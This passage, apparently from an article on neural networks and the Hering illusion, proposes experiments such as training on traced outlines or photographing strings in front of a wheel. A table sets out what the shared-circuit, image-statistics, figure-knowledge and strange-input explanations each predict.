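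Dujmović and colleagues studied images that resembled no particular object, so their result doesn't contradict the later one with slightly altered photographs. It does suggest that tests using the Hering figure should ask for the direction and amount of the bend, because a model can more easily match people's answers when the only choices are "straight" and "bent".

### Experiments that would separate the readings

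The most direct way to test the strange-input explanation is to train a network further on outlines traced from photographs, until it recognises objects in them as well as it does in photographs. Unlike random lines, traced outlines would keep roughly the same mix of crossing angles as the original scenes. The training set should contain no illusion figures. If the bow came only from unfamiliar input, it should shrink or change direction as the network improves. If it stayed the same, unfamiliarity would be a much less likely explanation.

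The reverse approach would be to put the figure into a more familiar kind of picture, such as a photograph of two taut strings in front of a bicycle wheel. The researcher would need a lens that keeps straight edges straight and, for comparison, a second photograph without the spokes.

Nobody appears to have run either test. The table lists them with other experiments proposed for the Hering illusion and gives the result each reading predicts. "Shared circuit" means that suppression between units tuned to different angles doesn't depend on the training images. If a network learned that suppression from photographs, the shared-circuit and shared-statistics readings would both be correct. The column on knowledge of the figure applies only to models trained on text.

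| Experiment | Shared circuit | Shared image statistics | Knowledge of the figure | Strange input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hering spokes with Wundt spokes | Bow reverses | Bow reverses | "Bent" for both; direction correct only if the model knows the rule | No reason to reverse |
| Train on outlines traced from photographs | Bow remains | Bow remains | Same answer | Bow shrinks or changes direction |
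| Photograph strings in front of a wheel | Bow remains | Bow remains | Weaker effect if the model fails to recognise the figure | Bow shrinks or changes direction |
| Train new copies from different random weights | Same direction in every copy | Same direction in every copy | Same answer if the text is the same | Direction may vary |
| Train on scenes where wide crossing angles are most common | Outward bow remains | Bow turns inward | Same answer | No clear prediction |
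| Remove suppression between units tuned to different angles | Bow disappears | Bow may remain | Answer may remain | No clear prediction |
| Give the lines equal real bows inward and outward | More inward bows judged straight | More inward bows judged straight | Same answer for both | No consistent difference in the human direction |
| Vary the distance between the line and the spokes' meeting point | Bow changes as it does in people | Bow changes with the crossing angles | Direction may be right, but not the amount | No orderly change |
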